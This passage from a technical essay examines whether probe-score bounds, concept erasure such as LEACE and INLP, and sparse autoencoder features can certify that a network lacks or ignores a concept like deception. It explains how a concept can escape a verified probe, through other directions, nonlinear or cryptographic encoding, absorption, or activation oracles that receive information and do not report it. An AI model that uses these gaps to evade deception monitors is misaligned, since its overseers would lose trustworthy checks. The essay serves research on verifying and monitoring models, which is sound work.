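Now suppose the concept adds 1 to both entries, so activations lie near (0, 0) when it is absent and near (1, 1) when it is present. A probe that reads only a₁, with a threshold of 0.5, passes every test. The developers then retrain the network until a verifier can prove that the score stays below 0.5. Training can achieve this by keeping a₁ low and leaving a₂ unchanged, so the concept now produces activations near (0, 1). The proof is correct, but any later layer that reads a₂ still receives information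 about the concept.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because training only has to find an easy way to satisfy the constraint. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) leaves open the related question of whether networks trained under limits on linearly readable information would learn to encode that information nonlinearly.

Real networks make some concepts readable in many directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for a concept, removes the directions it uses, trains another on what is left, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues applied it to parts of speech in BERT. After 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. A bound on the first classifier's score would not have constrained the scores of the later ones.

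Methods more flexible than linear probes can also fail to report a concept that is present. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. When these models had been trained only on the secret-word task and would give hints, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word in 94 per cent of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so in 71 per cent of cases, and those trained on a model with the same word in only 35 per cent. Probes could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received the information but failed to report it. With models trained to refuse questions about the word,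 all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

### Other layers, tokens and steps

A probe reads one layer, and the layer where probes work best may be the wrong one at which to bound a probe's score. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. BERT's predictions worsened most when the information was erased at layer 11, although linear probes detect parts of speech best at earlier layers.

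A low score at one layer does not imply a low score at the next. If an activation contains no information about a concept, later layers that receive only that activation contain none either (the data-processing inequality). Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out that this does not generally hold for information that a restricted class of probes can read. In the four-point example, logistic regression cannot detect the concept from the activation, but a threshold of 1 on the output of the two ReLUs detects it perfectly.

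In a language model, the engineers must also choose which tokens the probe reads. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested several options, including averaging the activations over all tokens before applying the probe. For a linear reading without a constant term, this gives the average of the tokens' readings, so if one token in 100 has a reading of 10 and the others have 0, the result is only 0.1. Applying the probe only to the last token leaves the readings at earlier tokens unbounded, and attention lets later layers retrieve information from those tokens.

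Information can also be split between the steps in which a model writes its answer, as in this example adapted from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the concept is the result of one fair coin toss, and a second, independent toss serves as a key. The activation at one step contains the key, and the activation at a later step contains only whether the two tosses differ. Each activation on its own is equally likely to take either value whatever the concept is, so no probe can detect the concept from either one alone, even though the two together determine it exactly.

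### Why removing what a probe reads can fail

Some researchers have tried to remove a concept from the activations instead of only bounding its probe score. INLP does this well only if its probes use the concept and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that probes can fail to meet this condition even when the concept has its own entries and these separate the two classes perfectly. Their proof concerns probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Such a probe will also use unrelated entries if they help to separate the examples nearest the boundary.

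For example, let a₁ represent the concept and a₂ some other feature. The training activations are (1, 1) and (3, −1) with the concept present, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) with it absent. The sign of a₁ is enough to classify all four. But the boundary a₁ = 0 is only 1 from the nearest examples, while the boundary a₁ + a₂ = 0 is about 1.41 from every example. The probe therefore computes a₁ + a₂.

A bound on a₁ + a₂ does not limit a₁. For example, the activation (2, −3) has a probe score of −1, which counts as "absent", although a₁ = 2 clearly indicates the concept.

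Removing the probe's direction doesn't work either. It turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which destroys the other feature in those examples. It turns (3, −1) into (2, −2) and (−3, 1) into (−2, 2), so the concept is still readable in those two.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested INLP on text classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it correctly should have left accuracy unchanged. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with the right answer, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Researchers sometimes take such a drop as evidence that a model was using the removed concept, a conclusion that would have been wrong in all these cases.

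Stopping INLP early can make a classifier depend more on the concept. On synthetic text in which the concept matched the right answer in 80 per cent of examples, Kumar, Tan and Sharma stopped INLP when accuracy began to drop. Changing the concept in the text then altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 per cent, more than it had before the removal.

They find similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a probe can no longer detect the concept. They prove that a probe can have the same accuracy on a network that still encodes the concept as on one that does not. Low probe accuracy is therefore no better proof of absence than a low score. Their theorems assume that the concept has separate entries and that the original activations stay fixed, but their experiments do not rely on these assumptions.

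### What a theorem about absence looks like

Belrose and colleagues call a concept linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of it achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. They prove that this is true exactly when every class has the same mean activation, so comparing class means can replace training a probe.

The proof in one direction uses the same convexity step as the four-point example. Let Z be the label, μ_z the mean activation of class z, and ℓ the loss. For any linear predictor,

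E[ℓ(w·a + b, Z)] ≥ Σ P(Z = z) ℓ(w·μ_z + b, z),

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over the classes. If every μ_z equals the overall mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss from always predicting w·μ + b. No linear predictor can therefore do better than the best constant.

The proof of the other direction uses the loss that logistic regression minimises. If a constant prediction minimises this loss, moving the weights slightly away from zero cannot reduce it, which is true only if the class means are equal.

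Unlike a bound on a score, this theorem covers every linear predictor at once, and the concept's labels are part of what it describes.

The LEACE method makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions correlated with the label, and reverses the rescaling. To erase a concept that is either present or absent, it removes at most one direction. To erase part of speech, which had 18 categories, from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

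In the example with activations near (0, 0) and (1, 1), suppose the classes are equally common and the two entries have equal and independent noise. LEACE then moves both class means to (0.5, 0.5) and keeps only the variation in a₁ − a₂, so neither entry works as a linear probe for the concept. LEACE also avoids the error in the example where the probe read a₁ + a₂. If the four activations in that example are equally likely, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which differ only in a₁. After LEACE, the activation depends only on a₂, which has the same average in both classes.

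### What equal means leave open

Both class means in the four-point example are (0, 0), so it already meets the theorem's condition. LEACE would leave the points unchanged, and two ReLUs would still detect the concept perfectly.

He, Li and colleagues found that this gap is large in practice. They used LEACE to erase facial attributes from four image models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, the average AUROC ranged across the image models from 0.538 to 0.554 for linear probes and from 0.863 to 0.903 for small neural networks.

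Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can hide a concept from all nonlinear probes without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept cryptographically. No practical probe could find it, so even many failed attempts would not prove that the information was absent.

The theorem also doesn't cover the share of errors a linear reading makes at a threshold, because it applies only to convex losses and this isn't one. Suppose a reading is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the reading is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth. The average reading is 0 either way, but a threshold of 0.5 catches 90 per cent of the cases where the concept is present, with no false alarms. He, Li and colleagues note the same limitation for AUROC, which would be 0.9 here.

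A reading can also have the same mean in two groups across a whole population but differ between them within the part that a specification covers. He, Li and colleagues studied chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted embeddings that reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Suppose 90 per cent of patients with a tube and 10 per cent of those without one have a collapsed lung. A reading that adds 1 for a tube and subtracts 1.25 for a collapsed lung then averages −0.125 in both groups, but among patients with the same diagnosis it is 1 higher for those with a tube.

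On the real X-rays, LEACE again reduced the linear probe's score to 0.5 on the fitting data. Within groups of new patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. He, Li and colleagues prove that part of this problem is unavoidable. If a concept and a task are associated, activations that keep a linear signal for the task cannot have the same mean for every value of the concept both overall and within each task group.

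LEACE also made the diagnosis harder to predict, reducing the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis reduced it only to 0.865, but classifiers could still detect tubes about as well as after LEACE. So the damage to useful features that Kumar, Tan and Sharma found can come from equalising the means of a concept that is correlated with the task, as well as from relying on a trained probe.

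Later layers can make an erased concept linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn and fits each eraser to activations changed by the earlier erasures. They used it to remove part-of-speech information from several language models. The loss of LLaMA 30B rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor based only on token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66, so the procedure probably damaged more than Pythia's part-of-speech information.

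A verifier's bound on a probe's score holds for every activation in a set, but it doesn't cover other probes. Linear erasure does cover all linear probes, though its guarantee holds only on average over the data used to fit it. New kinds of prompts can have different class means, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

### Absence of effect

Developers may not need the information to be absent. A language model has to represent deception to follow a novel about a swindler, and developers would want to keep that ability. They want to know whether deception influences the model's own answers. The best argument for bounding a probe's score is therefore that, if the head uses the concept only through the probe's direction, the bound limits the concept's effect on the output, even if the activation also encodes the concept in other directions.

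Let r be the reading and s the rest of the activation, so that the output is h(r, s). Suppose r always lies between l and t, and a change of 1 in r changes the output by at most L. The concept can then change the output by at most L(t − l) through r. For example, if the output is 2r plus a term that depends on s, and r stays between 0 and 0.1, this limit is 0.2. The calculation needs a lower bound on r as well as an upper one because the head might respond to a strongly negative reading.

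It also requires that the concept have no effect through s, which a bound on r cannot establish. Engineers could make every input satisfy the specification's upper bound by adding a step that moves any activation with a score above t along the probe's direction until its score equals t. In the example where the concept adds 1 to both entries, this step would limit a₁ but leave a₂ unchanged, so a head that reads a₂ would respond to the concept as before.

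To look for such a second route, researchers could take two inputs that differ in the concept, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. They would keep the probe's reading from the first input, replace the rest of its activation with the second input's, and run the head on the result. If the output changes as it would when the concept changes, there is another route. If it doesn't, they have ruled out a second route only for that pair.

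A verifier could cover many more cases by proving that the output stays nearly constant when s changes in specified ways. But someone would first have to specify every way the concept can change s, which again depends on labelled examples. The defence therefore replaces the assumption that the probe never misses with the assumption that the head has no other route to the concept.

That premise holds by construction for the guardrail classifiers of Kezins and colleagues, where the score alone determines whether a message is flagged. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a related result for a linear head that chooses between two outputs. If no linear classifier can predict a two-valued concept from the activation, the head's choice cannot reveal it either. (They judge classifiers by which side of a threshold the prediction falls on, so this result does not apply to the example with readings of 1 and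 −9.)

The result does not hold for heads with more outputs. Ravfogel and colleagues show this with four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant, arranged like the four-point example. The highest-scoring output of a four-output linear head can identify the quadrant an activation is in, and the quadrant determines the concept. The last layer of a language model is linear but scores thousands of tokens, so its linearity does not rule out this kind of leak.

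Evidence from language models suggests that a single probe reading may not capture a concept's whole effect. In a study of arithmetic, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues compared intervening on all the directions their probes used, typically nine, with intervening on at most five dimensions within them. The smaller interventions had about 61 per cent of the effect of the full ones, so bounding only those few dimensions would probably have left much of the concept's influence unbounded, even in a task as simple as two-digit arithmetic. They intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so their experiments do not measure effects that pass through earlier tokens.

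None of these studies shows that a large language model uses the concept of deception, or any comparably complex concept, through only one direction. Without that evidence, engineers who prove a bound on a deception probe can claim to limit the concept's effect on the output through the probe's direction, but not its total effect.

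## Whether a silent sparse autoencoder feature shows more

A bound on a probe's score constrains the activation along only one direction, and a concept can affect the output through others. A sparse autoencoder seems to avoid this problem because it expresses almost all of the activation as a sum of features. If the deception feature is zero, the sum has no deception term, which seems to rule out deception elsewhere in the activation.

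### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

For each activation a, the autoencoder computes a value fᵢ for every feature, which is either zero or positive, and rebuilds the activation as

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, usually of length 1, and c is a constant vector. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

over many millions of activations. The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second, whose weight is λ, penalises active features. Top-K autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the k largest values. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give 16,384 to 262,144 as the typical number of features, with fewer than 1 per cent active on any one input.

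Training a sparse autoencoder uses no labels, and researchers usually have a language model describe the features afterwards. Engineers can therefore get a feature for a concept without labelling any examples of it. The sparsity penalty is meant to give each concept its own feature. A feature that is off has an activation of exactly zero, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

Each of these advantages is smaller than it looks. Engineers still need labels to test whether the feature tracks the concept. A feature may also combine concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. For example, if every deceptive text in the data were also a sales pitch, one feature might represent both deception and sales pitches.

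Zero is not a special value either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a feature computed with a ReLU is active on a half-space, just as a linear probe is, so it can't separate any concept that a linear probe can't. They prove that one feature can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region around the concept's activations shares no point with the smallest convex region around the other activations. In the four-point example from the previous section, both regions contain (0, 0), so no single feature can separate the concept. Two features could do it together, one active when a₁ + a₂ is above −1 and the other when it is below 1, because they are active at the same time only when the concept is present.

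### The part that the autoencoder leaves out

Let u be a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, and let e = a − â be the leftover, the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction. Then

u·(a − c) = f₁(u·d₁) + f₂(u·d₂) + … + u·e.

If the concept's feature is off, one term of this sum is zero, but the concept can still be present in the terms of other features or in the leftover.

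If the leftover e has length r, then its contribution u·e is at most r, and it equals r when e points along u. Suppose the activation is (10, 1), the concept is the second entry, and the autoencoder has a feature only for the first. The reconstruction is then (10, 0), which captures 99 per cent of the activation's squared length, but the leftover is (0, 1), which has length r = 1 and contains the whole concept.

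A reconstruction that captures 99 per cent of an activation's squared length leaves a leftover vector one tenth as long as the activation. At 90 per cent, the leftover is almost a third as long. A specification that requires a feature to be off should therefore also require the leftover's length to stay below some r. If the other features contribute at most q along u, the concept's component is at most q + r.

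This limit is loose for most directions. If the leftover pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its component along u would typically be only about r/64. But if the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the leftover contains the concept's component whenever the concept is present, so its direction is not random with respect to that concept.

Proving that the leftover is never longer than r is also much harder than proving that a feature is off, because the leftover depends on every feature and the verifier has to handle tens of thousands of ReLUs or thresholds. Engineers could instead measure the leftover at run time and raise an alarm when it is longer than r. The covered set then needs to include only activations whose leftover is no longer than r.

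If engineers already know the direction u, they can bound u·a directly, as they would for any linear probe. Limiting the leftover's length is useful for directions they do not know.

### What a faithfulness certificate covers

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measured how much the leftover matters to a language model's predictions. They replaced the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and ran the remaining layers unchanged, using text from C4, a large collection of English web pages. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the results depended heavily on which layer's activation they replaced.

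| Layer | Same top prediction as the original model | Loss with the reconstruction (bits) | Lowest possible certificate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 26.29 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 17.05 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 10.72 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.17 |

The original model's loss was 5.29 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 16.97. The researchers averaged each prediction with a uniform guess to keep the loss bounded, which raises the model's loss. The early layers may look worse than they are, because the researchers kept only the largest features for each input, regardless of the rule used to train the autoencoder. The layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

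The certificate in the last column is an upper limit on the original model's average loss, computed by way of the autoencoder. It adds three quantities:

- the loss of the model when it runs on reconstructions that use only features seen in an earlier sample of text
- the average change in loss that reconstruction causes
- the chance that a new passage needs a feature missing from that sample, multiplied by the largest possible change in loss

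At layer 30, these are about 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, which add up to the 7.17 in the table. With 10,000 test passages, a margin for sampling error raises the certificate to 7.92 bits. This bound holds with high probability for text drawn at random from the same source.

Testing the model directly gives a limit of 5.50 bits on its loss, so this indirect method isn't needed for that. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal want to know whether reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, and they count a certificate as informative if it beats uniform guessing. Layers 4 to 16 would fail even this easy standard with any amount of test data, which is a bad sign for specifications over features in the first half of this model.

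Even a much tighter certificate would not show that a feature's label is correct. Swapping the labels "deception" and "punctuation" would leave all three quantities unchanged. The certificate also falls short of a specification because it covers an average instead of every case. If the autoencoder dropped a concept that appears in one passage in 10,000, and the loss on that passage changed by the maximum of about 17 bits, the average would change by less than 0.002 bits.

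Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the meaning of individual features is outside the scope of their work. They found that reassigning the values to randomly chosen features made the reconstruction far worse, but they point out that a dictionary no person could interpret might be just as sensitive to this change.

### When another feature takes over

A concept's feature can also stay silent when the concept is present, even if the reconstruction is perfect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe how a more specific feature can take over from a general one, which they call absorption.

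The main example is a feature for words that start with S. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as perpendicular unit vectors s and t. The activation for "short" is then s + t, since "short" always starts with S. With one feature for each direction, both features have the value 1 and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. But the autoencoder can instead give the "short" feature the combined direction (s + t)/√2 and the value √2, and set the "starts with S" feature to 0. The reconstruction is just as accurate, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

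The "starts with S" feature can do this by computing s·a − t·a, which is 0 for "short" and 1 for other words that start with S. A verifier could prove that the feature is off on a covered set full of activations for "short", with a leftover of exactly zero. Moving the threshold would not help, because the feature's sum is also 0 for words that start with other letters. A probe trained on labelled words could use s·a, which separates "short" from those words.

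Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one published autoencoder for its third layer, a feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but was off for "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction aligned with a probe for the letter only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but its value was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing everything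 in it except the component along the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the first letter that the main feature missed.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concluded that changing their size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it. More training data may not help either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on far less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens.

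The takeover can also go the other way. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for cases in which related concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a single feature for fruit. They analyse a version of the training objective that charges λ for each active feature. Suppose k related concepts are present at once and each differs from the shared direction by a vector of length α. Separate features cost kλ. One shared feature costs λ plus a squared error of kα², so it is cheaper when

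λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two concepts and α = 0.5, this happens when λ is above 0.5. The difference between an apple and a pear is then part of the leftover, and there may be no apple feature to use in a specification.

### Concepts split across several features

Chanin and colleagues also found an autoencoder with two features for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Even if engineers prove that one is off, the other can still be active. If they can recognise both features, they can easily fix this by writing a specification that requires both to be off.

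To find the parts, researchers can train a probe on the values of one feature, then two, then three, and see when adding another clearly improves its accuracy. This needs labelled examples of the whole concept, which engineers hoped to avoid by using features.

Some splits follow no recognisable boundary. Kim and colleagues give the example of two features that each respond to an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. An engineer who looks at either one alone could easily take it for the complete concept of mathematics, so checking features one at a time does not reveal the split.

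### Features that miss texts like their own examples

People usually describe a feature from texts that activate it, but those texts cannot show which texts the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They did not give the language model a description of the feature, so a bad description could not cause a low score.

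They sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that met their conditions for a fair test. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a description of the feature predicted well where it would be active. Yet 82 of these high-scoring features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

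The low scores could have come from poor imitations, so people compared new passages with a feature's examples without knowing each passage's source. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate the feature.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. It also fell with dictionary size in smaller autoencoders of seven designs. Among autoencoders of the same size, those with more active features per input had higher sensitivity.

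An average of 0.86 means that features miss about one in seven passages closely modelled on their own examples. The miss rate for a whole concept could be higher. For example, a feature for deception might respond only to one kind of lie, and the language model would then write more lies of that kind. The selection also favoured common, simple features, because a feature had to be active on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens and stay active when the researchers shortened those passages. In the largest dictionaries, 79 per cent of features failed these conditions. A feature for deception might well be among them, since deception is rare in ordinary text and often depends on a long context.

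Each feature is scored on only ten new passages, so even a perfect score is weak evidence about any single feature, just as catching ten lies out of ten was weak evidence about the probe.

### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

If features were the network's own concepts, autoencoders trained separately on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them.

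Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2's activations. On average, a feature from one run had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These rarely recurring features mattered less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, and more often responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or parts of words.

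These figures may overstate how far a specification would carry over. Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as counterparts if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of 45 degrees. The directions they compare are also the ones used to rebuild the activation, but whether a feature is off depends on the separate weights that compute its value.

Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and matched their features to those of a version trained on 500 million tokens. A match required a cosine above 0.7 for both sets of weights. For one Top-K design, 2 per cent of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. For ReLU autoencoders, the figures were 28 and 47 per cent. The reconstructions were already close to those of the full version, so a good reconstruction does not show that training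 has settled on particular features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, although the individual directions differ. Suppose one dictionary describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). For the activation (1, 1), both features of the first dictionary are on, but the (0.71, −0.71) feature of the second is off because of how the training run happened to divide the plane.

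A proof about a feature remains correct for the autoencoder whose weights it used. But if the feature has no counterpart in autoencoders from other training runs, there is less reason to think it corresponds to anything the network distinguishes. Engineers writing a specification should train several autoencoders and choose a feature that appears in more than one of them.

### Choosing between a feature and a probe

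A linear probe is better for a specification that bounds a concept or uses it as a condition, because misses undermine both forms. Absorption, splitting and low sensitivity all cause misses, and engineers cannot always correct them by moving the threshold. In the tests by Chanin and colleagues, no autoencoder's best features identified first letters as well as linear probes did. Probes need labels, but Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments suggest that a few examples of the concept can be enough to train one.

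Features are better suited to specifications that require a reason for an output. False alarms undermine these specifications, and Chanin and colleagues found that very sparse autoencoders tend to learn features with few false alarms and many misses. Suppose engineers require the model to answer "S" only when the feature for S is on. The proof fails on "short", where the feature is off but the answer is correct, and this counterexample reveals the miss to the engineers. If the specification instead required the feature to stay off, the same miss would have helped the proof succeed. The engineers would still need an intervention to show that the answer depends on the feature.

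Features are also useful before anyone has a concept to label. Engineers can take the cases that a probe gets wrong, run them through an autoencoder and see which features are unusually active. If a feature for formal language is active in most of a deception probe's false alarms, they can write honest answers in formal language, add them to the training data and test the new probe on other formal, honest answers.

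## Combining the proof with the measured concept link

A proof connects a reading to an output, and labelled tests measure how often the reading misses the concept. Together they give an upper bound on how often the network gives an unsafe output when the concept is present. Cheng and colleagues outline this combination for a right-bend classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

### From the error table to a bound

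They sort all inputs into four groups and give each a probability.

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier detects a bend | α | β |
| Classifier detects no bend | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

Here γ is the chance that an input shows a bend and the classifier misses it. This is smaller than the miss rate, the share of bends that the classifier misses. If 2 per cent of images show a bend and the classifier misses 10 per cent of those, γ is 0.2 per cent.

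The proof does not cover the inputs counted in γ, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that the correctness claim holds with probability 1 − γ. Their formula leaves out activations outside the covered set S. To include these, suppose the road bends right and the network steers far left. The proof rules this out if the activation is in S and the classifier detects the bend. So either the classifier missed the bend or the activation is outside S, which gives

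P(bend and far left) ≤ γ + P(bend and outside S).

We call a bend an escape if the classifier misses it or its activation lies outside S. The network can steer far left on a bend only if that bend is an escape.

Cheng and colleagues add the condition that the network must behave safely on any training image of a bend that the classifier misses. The inequality holds without this condition, because γ already counts such images. But if engineers know of an image on which the car steers the wrong way, they should fix the fault however small γ is.

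Putting numbers into the inequality requires several assumptions:

- The proof is correct for the network that actually runs, including its rounding.
- The network, classifier, threshold and covered set are the same in the proof, in the tests and in use, and nobody used the test cases to choose them.
- The labels are correct, and people found the test cases without using the classifier. If they had searched for bends with the classifier, its misses would never have entered the test.
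- The test cases are independent draws from the bends that the system will meet in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call the probabilities of the inputs in use the operational profile.
- Engineers know roughly how common bends are in use.

### Working the numbers

Suppose the classifier detects the bend in all of 1,000 independent test cases. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. So with 95 per cent confidence, the miss rate is at most 0.3 per cent. A single miss would raise this limit to about 0.47 per cent.

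*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to bound the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It divides the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower limit, which would give 0.37 per cent here. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, so 0.3 per cent is the right figure.

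If bends make up 2 per cent of inputs, γ is at most 0.02 × 0.003 = 0.00006, or 0.006 per cent. A camera taking ten frames per second records 36,000 frames an hour, so this limit allows an average of about two missed frames an hour. Whether two missed frames matter depends on how the car responds over time. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) combines a classifier's measured error rates with a model of the controller to compute the probability that the whole system meets a formal requirement about its behaviour over time.

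The other term in the sum may be much larger. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 bends have activations outside S. The 95 per cent limit on the share of escapes is then about 2.9 per cent, and the limit on the whole sum is 0.058 per cent, almost ten times the miss term alone. Counting all escapes together avoids combining two separate 95 per cent limits, which together might hold with only 90 per cent confidence.

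A run-time monitor can raise an alarm at bends outside S. If the car always responds safely to an alarm, only misses inside S can lead to an unsafe result, and the limit returns to 0.006 per cent. If it sometimes fails to respond safely, the chance of such a failure must be added to that limit.

It is easy to treat cases as independent when they are not. A thousand frames could come from only 20 bends, with 50 nearly identical frames of each. Treating each bend as one case gives a limit of 13.9 per cent on the share of bends with a miss, instead of 0.3 per cent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the same point about language-model agents, where a monitor may have several chances to raise an alarm during one task. If each chance has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the chances are independent, a task with ten chances has a 40 per cent risk of at least one. In one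 of Gao's experiments, the procedure set no threshold because the data contained only 23 independent harmless cases, and certifying a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 29.

Reporting γ without the miss rate is also misleading. A classifier that never detects a bend has a miss rate of 100 per cent, but if bends make up 2 per cent of inputs, its γ is only 2 per cent. The formula would then give the correctness claim a 98 per cent probability, even though the proof would be empty.

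### The sum for the other two forms

When the specification requires a concept for an output, the bound depends on false alarms instead of misses. For example, if the specification requires wheels for "truck", the chance that the network outputs "truck" on an image without wheels is at most β plus the chance that the activation is outside S.

The sum works less well for a bound. Suppose a verifier proves that a deception probe stays below its threshold throughout S. The probe then misses every deceptive answer whose activation is in S. If the probe detects all 1,000 deceptive answers in a test, none of their activations can be in S, so the test provides no direct evidence about how the probe handles deception inside S.

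If future deceptive answers resemble the test cases, the arithmetic still implies that at most 0.3 per cent of them have activations in S. But if the researchers produced the test cases by instructing the model to lie, and the covered inputs contain no such instructions, any deception on those inputs would probably be of a different kind, and the limit would not apply to it. The same test would support the same limit without the proof, because it shows that the probe detects nearly all deception of the tested kind, and anyone can see when the probe raises an alarm. All the proof adds is a guarantee, before the model is in use, that the probe will raise no alarms inside S.

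### Testing the output directly

Engineers could also run the driving network on the same 1,000 bends and check the steering. If it never steers far left on them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it does so on at most 0.3 per cent of all bends, which is again 0.006 per cent of all inputs. This test needs no classifier, covered set or verifier.

For a single property of a fixed network, the direct test never gives a worse limit than the combined claim on the same data. If the proof is correct, every bend on which the network steers far left is an escape, so a test can't contain more failures than escapes, and it may contain many fewer. In the example with 20 activations outside S, the network may have steered correctly on all 20, and the direct test would then give a limit of 0.3 per cent instead of 2.9 per cent.

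The direct test requires someone to recognise an unsafe output, which is easy for a steering value but harder for text. Nazeri and colleagues assume an oracle that labels each answer harmful or harmless, and suggest using a trained classifier or human moderators. If the oracle makes mistakes, the direct test also depends on a concept link. But a specification that uses a concept as a condition also needs a formal definition of an unsafe output, and engineers can apply that definition in a direct test.

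The proof therefore has to justify itself in some way other than by a better limit for this one property.

### One link for many properties

A validated link can support any number of output properties. Suppose engineers prove 50 properties that all use the same classifier, threshold and covered set as their condition. Only escapes can violate any of these properties, so the limit on escapes also limits the share of bends on which at least one property fails.

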